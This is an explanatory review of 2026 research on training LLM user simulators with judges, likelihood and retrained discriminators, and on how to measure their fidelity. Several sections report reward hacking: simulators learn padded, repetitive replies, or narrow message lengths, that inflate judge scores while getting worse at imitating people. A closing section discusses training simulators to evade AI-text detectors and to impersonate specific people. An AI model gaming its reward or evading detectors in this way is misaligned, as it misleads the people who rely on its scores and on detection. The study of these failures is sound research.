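Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026), in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next line of a conversation between two people. The data came from DailyDialog, a collection of about 13,000 dialogues that people wrote to reflect everyday talk. Two versions learned from a judge, another copy of the same model. The judge scored each reply on how closely it matched the meaning of the real one and how much of the real reply's information it kept. Two other versions learned to give the real reply a high probability. In each pair, one version wrote out its reasoning before it replied.

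Without reasoning, raising the likelihood is ordinary cloning. With reasoning, the probability of the real reply y in context x is an average over all the thoughts z that the model might have had first, which is hard to optimise directly. Gandhi and colleagues maximised a lower bound instead:

log p(y|x) = log E_z[p(y|x,z)] ≥ E_z[log p(y|x,z)].

The gradient of this bound has two terms. The first is cloning with a sampled thought in the context, which raises the probability of the real reply after that thought. The second is reinforcement learning on the thoughts, which makes a thought more likely if the real reply was more probable after it than after the other thoughts sampled for the same context.

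| Training | Mean log-probability of real replies | Wins against the real reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Cloning | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Likelihood with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Similarity judge, no reasoning | −4.4 | 0% |
| Similarity judge with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge's scores rose throughout training even as the models got worse at predicting people. The models had learned to write long, over-accommodating replies, to repeat earlier lines and to offer several possible replies in parentheses. Filters and a reward for suitable length stopped some of these tricks, but the models learned others. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge that was too expensive to use in training.

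The lower bound can make a reasoning model look worse than it is. Suppose people agree half the time and disagree half the time, and half the model's thoughts lead it to agree and half to disagree. If each thought gives its own reply a probability of 0.98 and the other reply 0.02, the model matches people exactly. The real reply then has a log-probability of −0.69, but the bound averages −1.97. This effect may account for some of the fall to −10.2, but it can't explain why the judge-trained models lost every comparison.

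The human test was small, with two annotators judging 100 samples per model, so the 2.5-point gap between cloning and likelihood with reasoning could easily be chance. The annotators also chose the reply they found more natural and appropriate in context, which is slightly different from choosing the reply they thought a person wrote. A simulator could therefore win by writing more considerate replies than people do.

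### Asking a judge which reply is human

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* that a simulator shouldn't have to match the one recorded reply, because the same person could answer the same message in many ways. This is a good objection to a similarity score, but a weaker one to likelihood, because a model trained to maximise likelihood learns the whole range of replies when there are enough recordings.

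Their method, Turing-RL, trains an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a particular person. The model sees some of the person's earlier conversations and a short description of their habits that another model wrote. One dataset contains chats with AI assistants and the other contains Reddit discussions. After cloning, the model trains on a reward from a fixed judge with 397 billion parameters. The judge compares the simulator's reply with the real one and gives a score s from 1 (the real reply looks more human) to 7 (the simulator's does). The reward is

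r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6.

Wang and colleagues capped the score at 5 because, in early experiments, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge rated as much more human than the real ones. They also penalised replies that were much longer or shorter than the real reply, and instructed the judge to check for faults such as text copied from the person's history.

They then asked 360 people to read a user's history and pick which of two replies that user had written. Each figure is the share of 600 judgements in which people picked the simulator's reply:

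| | Chat | Reddit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloning | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Similarity reward | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Turing-RL | 0.57 | 0.50 |

On chat, Turing-RL's leads over cloning (p = 0.044) and the similarity reward (p = 0.022) are statistically significant. On Reddit, it beat cloning but not the similarity reward.

A perfect copy of the user would win half the time. By that standard, the cloned simulator was already about right on chat, and Turing-RL overshot, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.52 to 0.62 for its win rate. The reward encourages overshooting even with the cap. An exact copy would sometimes look more human than the real reply and sometimes less. If the judge gave it a 6 half the time and a 2 half the time, its average reward would be 0.42, whereas a simulator that always got a 5 would average 0.67. Reddit is better evidence for the method, because the cloned simulator was recognisable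 there and Turing-RL raised the win rate to one half.

Fooling human judges half the time doesn't prove that a simulator matches real users either, since the judges may miss differences. When Wang and colleagues gave the same task to Claude Sonnet 4.6, it identified the real reply at least as accurately as the human majority in most of the comparisons.

### Retraining the discriminator

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, combined adversarial training with rewards for carrying out a task. Their simulator, UserLM-2.0, follows the same cloning recipe as UserLM and then trains by reinforcement learning on whole conversations with an assistant. The reward is

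quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or starts writing the assistant's side, and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of the user's goals that the simulator expresses. A language model checks this against a more detailed list of goals than the simulator sees, so the simulator can't score well just by paraphrasing its instructions. The termination reward is positive if the simulator ends the conversation after covering every goal, and negative if it ends the conversation too soon.

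The reward for naturalness comes from a discriminator with 395 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the judge in Turing-RL. Its input is the task and all of the user's messages, and the reward is 1 if its output D is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Gul and colleagues retrained it every 25 steps, taking half of the training data from the latest 25 steps and half from earlier ones, similar to the pool of old answers that Ma and colleagues used.

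In the evaluation of UserLM-2.0, a conversation counts as valid if it passes the quality check, ends properly, covers at least 80% of the goals and is classified as human-written by at least one of three discriminators. The first discriminator is trained only on the simulator under test, the second is trained on many simulators, and the third is Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations 46.2% of the time, compared with 27.8% for the behaviour-cloned model it started from and 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. Real conversations met the same standard 80.2% of the time.

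The table compares ways of rewarding naturalness. The three middle columns give the average score out of 100 from each discriminator, where a higher score means more human:

| Simulator | Trained on this simulator alone | Trained on many simulators | Pangram | Fools at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloned starting point | 25.3 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 68.2% |
| Retrained discriminator (UserLM-2.0) | 9.4 | 36.1 | 59.2 | 71.8% |
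| No naturalness reward | 6.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 | 42.0% |
| Fixed discriminator | 0.8 | 3.2 | 10.1 | 11.3% |
| LLM judge, rating from 1 to 5 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 13.1 | 14.0% |
| LLM judge, picking the human | 1.0 | 4.9 | 23.1 | 24.5% |

This is the clearest evidence so far for retraining a discriminator when simulating users. Simulators trained against a fixed discriminator or an LLM judge became less natural than one trained with no naturalness reward. The one trained against the fixed discriminator settled on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that the discriminator reliably classified as human.

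Whether reinforcement learning made the simulator more natural than cloning depends on the test. The pass rate rose slightly, from 68.2% to 71.8%, but only Pangram's score improved. The score from the specialised discriminator, the strictest of the three, fell from 25.3 to 9.4. A simulator that matched people exactly would score 50 with the best possible discriminator. The gap was wider for the simulator trained without the coverage and termination rewards, which had the highest pass rate of all, 81.2%, but scored only 2.7 with the specialised discriminator.

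The gain in valid conversations therefore came mostly from doing the task better. Coverage rose from 76% to 88%, and the share of conversations the simulator ended rose from 62.5% to 82.8%. Gul and colleagues acknowledge that improving on the cloned model's naturalness remains an open problem.

The training records suggest why. The simulator learned to fool each discriminator in turn, but after retraining, each discriminator could recognise the conversations from before its retraining as simulated. That wouldn't happen if the simulator's conversations matched human ones. The run lasted only 156 steps, so more training or more frequent retraining of the discriminator might have brought the simulator closer, but the task rewards could also have kept pulling it away from human behaviour.

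### Why the results conflict

The three studies used judges of very different strength:

| Study | Judge's parameters | What the judge decides | Effect of the reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 3 billion | How similar the reply is to the real one | Much worse than cloning |
| Wang and colleagues | 397 billion | Which reply is human | Better than cloning |
| Gul and colleagues | 9 billion | Which conversation is human, or how natural it is | Much worse than cloning |

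The choice of question can't explain the whole pattern. Wang and colleagues also tried a similarity reward, which did no worse than cloning on chat and better on Reddit. Gul and colleagues asked their judge which conversation was human, as in Turing-RL, but it failed.

A stronger judge, together with the cap and the length penalty, is the more likely explanation. The 9-billion-parameter judge picked the real conversation only 71% of the time when Gul and colleagues tested its instructions, and simulators trained with LLM judges wrote as many as 400 words per message. But no study changed only the size of the judge, and the tasks also differed. Turing-RL is trained on one reply at a time within real conversations, whereas UserLM-2.0 has to produce a whole new conversation.

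The apparent disagreement about likelihood is easier to resolve, because Wang and colleagues tested only part of the likelihood method. They compared Turing-RL with the reasoning method of Gandhi and colleagues, but left out its cloning term because training was more stable without it. The remaining objective rewards useful thoughts but doesn't directly raise the probability of the real reply. A language model judged the results of this version worse than those of both the similarity reward and Turing-RL, so they didn't show it to human raters. Their study therefore doesn't establish that a judge beats the full likelihood method, though it does show that a strong judge can improve a cloned simulator, since Turing-RL started from one.

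A retrained discriminator also differs in principle from a judge, because it can detect when a simulator's replies vary too little. Suppose 60% of users write "still broken" after a failed fix and 40% paste the error message, while the simulator always writes "still broken". A judge that compares one pair of replies at a time would not penalise this, because a person might well write "still broken" and the judge has no information about how often the simulator writes it. A discriminator trained on this simulator's output would give "still broken" a D of 0.38 and a pasted error a D close to 1, so it would reward more variety. Wang and colleagues also evaluated replies individually, so their results can't show whether Turing-RL has this fault.

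The discriminator for UserLM-2.0 has a different limitation, because its input excludes the assistant's replies. When Gul and colleagues included them, it could identify every simulated conversation from the assistant's style, which the simulator can't change. Leaving them out solved this, but the discriminator now has to classify the user's actions without much of the state that prompted them. A simulator that largely ignored the assistant could still pass. Comparing real and simulated replies to the same recorded conversation would avoid this, but the simulator would no longer be trained to recover from its own mistakes.

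### Assistants as users

Gul and colleagues tested six assistants prompted to act as users, with instructions to make typos and reveal information gradually, as in the tests of Naous and colleagues. The most convincing, GPT-5.6-Sol, fooled at least one discriminator only 10.2% of the time, and the others did so between 2.1% and 4.9% of the time.

They did somewhat better on simple tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol passed 36% of the time when the user had a single goal, but 3% when there were seven. The detailed measurements help to explain why:

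- In their first message, real users expressed 56% of their goals on average. Two of the prompted assistants, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, expressed between 70% and 77%.
- Real users wrote a median of 34 words per goal, and the prompted assistants wrote between 77 and 190.
- A third of real users' messages only repeated goals they had already mentioned. For the prompted assistants, the figure was between 36% and 57%.

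Preference training, which rewards the clear and complete messages that people approve of, could explain these results, but they don't isolate its effect. Companies also train these assistants on example answers and on tasks that a program can check, and none of that training teaches a model to be a user. A proper test would compare the same model just before and just after preference training, with both versions playing users.

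Assistant training also doesn't make a model permanently unsuitable for simulating users. Gul and colleagues built UserLM-2.0 from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model. The Llama model passed 2.6% of the time when prompted to play a user and 68.2% after cloning on real users' messages. Naous and colleagues found that a model without assistant training was a better starting point, but the data a model is trained on afterwards seems to matter much more.

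### Criticism in words

A single score doesn't identify what was wrong with a simulator's message. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model called DITTO on written criticism as well as scores. DITTO writes a reply, a judge scores it and explains its faults, and DITTO writes a second reply given the criticism. This is repeated several times. Training then compares the first and second replies and makes the higher-scoring ones more probable, so that the model learns to write the improved version without criticism.

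Sun and colleagues tested DITTO on ten tasks that involve imitating or understanding people. Two of them simulate users of AI assistants:

| | Before training | Trained on scores alone | DITTO | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MirrorBench (whole conversations) | 0.547 | 0.683 | 0.713 | 0.536 |
| Tests based on UserLM (single messages) | 0.469 | 0.863 | 0.930 | 0.575 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning on the tasks, and the criticism added a little more. With about 100 test items per task, some of that added gain could be chance. Criticism helped more clearly in a social game where characters have secrets. DITTO kept the secrets better, while training on scores alone made the model worse at keeping them, because a combined score gives little weight to a minor fault.

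DITTO's judge is fixed and comments on one attempt at a time. Its feedback can flag a message as too polite, but it can't show that the simulator is polite in nine conversations out of ten when people are polite in six. The method is therefore better suited to removing obvious faults than to matching how often people behave in a given way.

### How to measure fidelity

A simulator can do well on one measure, whether likelihood, success at fooling a judge, or usefulness for building assistants, and poorly on another. UserLM predicts real users' messages well, but only 47.6% of its conversations passed the quality check in Gul and colleagues' tests. A simulator can also score well on likelihood despite having a habit that people almost never have. And likelihood can't be used to evaluate conversations with a new assistant, because there is no record of what real users would have written.

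Researchers have tried to fill this gap with many other measures. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) groups them into naturalness, resemblance to a particular user, and coverage of the whole population. In its example of a biased measure, one simulator scored far higher than the others on a test of naturalness, but its developers had optimised its prompts using the same list of behaviours as the test.

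Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested measures of simulator quality by sabotaging a simulator in ten ways, such as making it approve broken work, pursue the wrong goal or favour one assistant over the others. They then checked whether each measure gave the sabotaged simulator a lower score. Of four earlier sets of measures, two detected six of the ten faults, one detected five and one detected none. All four missed the favouritism, although it changed which assistants ranked highest. Some of the combined scores rose when the simulator approved broken work.

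Zhou and colleagues propose measuring fidelity at three levels: whether the simulator ranks assistants correctly, whether its users as a group behave like real ones, and whether each simulated user keeps the goals, constraints and personality of the person it represents. Their measures detected all ten faults, but this result is less impressive because they chose the faults with the same three levels in mind. They tested six simulators on 351 real sessions, and none was best at all three levels.

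A simulator may match how often people do each thing but do it at the wrong times. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares how real and simulated users respond when an assistant challenges something they have said. Suppose real users object 40% of the time after a challenge and 10% of the time after agreement, and the assistant challenges them half the time and agrees the other half. A simulator that objects 25% of the time in both cases has the right overall rate. But with a new assistant that always agrees, it would object two and a half times as often as real users, misrepresenting how people respond to flattery.

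The main GPT-based simulator in that study had a fault of this kind. Its rate of objections changed far less than real users' did, and it often just restated its request. A second GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude behaved more like real users. The main simulator mostly objected when the assistant was factually wrong, and sometimes corrected the very opinion it was supposed to hold. Giving it examples of real users didn't help, but a prompt that limited what it was supposed to know did.

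Language models can still be useful for comparing simulators. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), the researchers themselves judged which of two simulations was more faithful. Their choices agreed with a model's scores 80.5% of the time when the scores differed by one point and 97.4% when they differed by three or more. That is accurate enough to spot large differences between finished simulators, but it doesn't make the model a safe reward, because training would push the simulator towards outputs that the model scores wrongly.

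### Do better simulators lead to better assistants?

In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) measured how much unrealistic simulated users inflate an assistant's success rate. They used τ-bench, a test in which an assistant handles customers' requests using software tools. The same assistant succeeded 63.6% of the time with real users and between 82.4% and 84.4% of the time when leading commercial models played the user. When two small pretrained models played the user, the success rate was about 15 percentage points too low. With simulators that researchers had trained to imitate users, it was within 10.3 points of the rate with real users.

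A matching success rate doesn't show that a simulator can substitute for people, because the simulator could be too helpful on some tasks and too confusing on others. But a 20-point error in that rate rules out the prompted models as substitutes here.

Training an assistant is a harder test of a simulator, because the assistant can learn to exploit the simulator's faults. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, the study in which people preferred an assistant trained with a cloned simulator, also tested larger simulators. In automated tests on real users' requests, the assistant trained with a 7-billion-parameter cloned simulator beat the original assistant 67.9% of the time, and the one trained with a 32-billion-parameter cloned simulator beat it 75.0% of the time. Larger prompted simulators brought no significant improvement. Giving the prompted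 simulator personalities such as "impatient" helped, but not enough to match cloning.

The benefits were largest for open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and there was no significant difference for mathematics or programming. The assistant trained with a prompted simulator had never encountered users in training who were vague or changed direction, and it also fell further behind as conversations with the cloned simulator went on.

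Phan and colleagues found a similar advantage with MIMESIS, a simulator trained on real conversations and on users' explanations of why they wrote what they did. They also trained it to show 13 awkward but realistic habits, such as changing the requirements halfway through. Assistants trained with MIMESIS did better than those trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with each of nine simulators. This shows that the assistants learned something general, but because the tests also used simulated users, it doesn't show how much real users would benefit.

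Other results are less clear-cut. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, a small assistant's satisfaction ratings improved with every simulator the researchers tried, including a prompted one. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compared prompted simulators with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters and found neither reliably better, though it trained each assistant only once. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), strategies for asking questions carried over to real people even though the simulated users were imperfect. People answered fewer questions when they used the trained assistant, which the researchers' simple model of impatience was not designed to capture. The researchers suggest that people may stop once they feel they have said enough.

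None of these studies trained an assistant with a simulator like UserLM-2.0, whose discriminator keeps learning. UserLM-2.0 produces usable conversations more often than the cloned model it started from, which should make it better for training assistants. But a specialised discriminator can more easily recognise its conversations as simulated, and an assistant might learn to rely on the features that distinguish them from human ones. Training one assistant with each simulator and having people compare the two assistants would show which effect is larger.

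### Whose behaviour, and who might misuse it

A simulator can only represent the people in its data. Gul and colleagues started with about 3.2 million conversations and kept 199,249, or 6%. They removed conversations in languages other than English, conversations with only one user message, and many that followed a template. These choices are reasonable for training, but they mean that "human" in their results refers to English speakers who sent at least two messages. A perfect discriminator trained on this data would reward the simulator for imitating only those users.

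Imitating particular people raises a more serious concern. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained to be indistinguishable from someone, given examples of their writing, is well suited to impersonating them. Such a model could make fraud more convincing and easier to commit on a large scale. They recommend watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that identify generated text) and better detectors.

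Adversarial training is designed to make a model's output harder to detect. UserLM-2.0 fooled Pangram more often than the behaviour-cloned model it started from, although Pangram wasn't used in its training. More encouragingly, the specialised discriminator gave the same simulator a low score, which shows that a detector trained on a particular model's output can still recognise that output. A developer who releases a simulator could release such a detector with it, but anyone able to retrain the simulator could then train it against the detector.

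A simulator trained by cloning chat logs may repeat private information from them. Gul and colleagues suggest using training methods that protect privacy or replacing the logs with realistic synthetic conversations. Synthetic data would reduce the risk only if the model that writes it doesn't repeat the same private details, and the simulator would also learn to copy any unrealistic habits in that model's writing.
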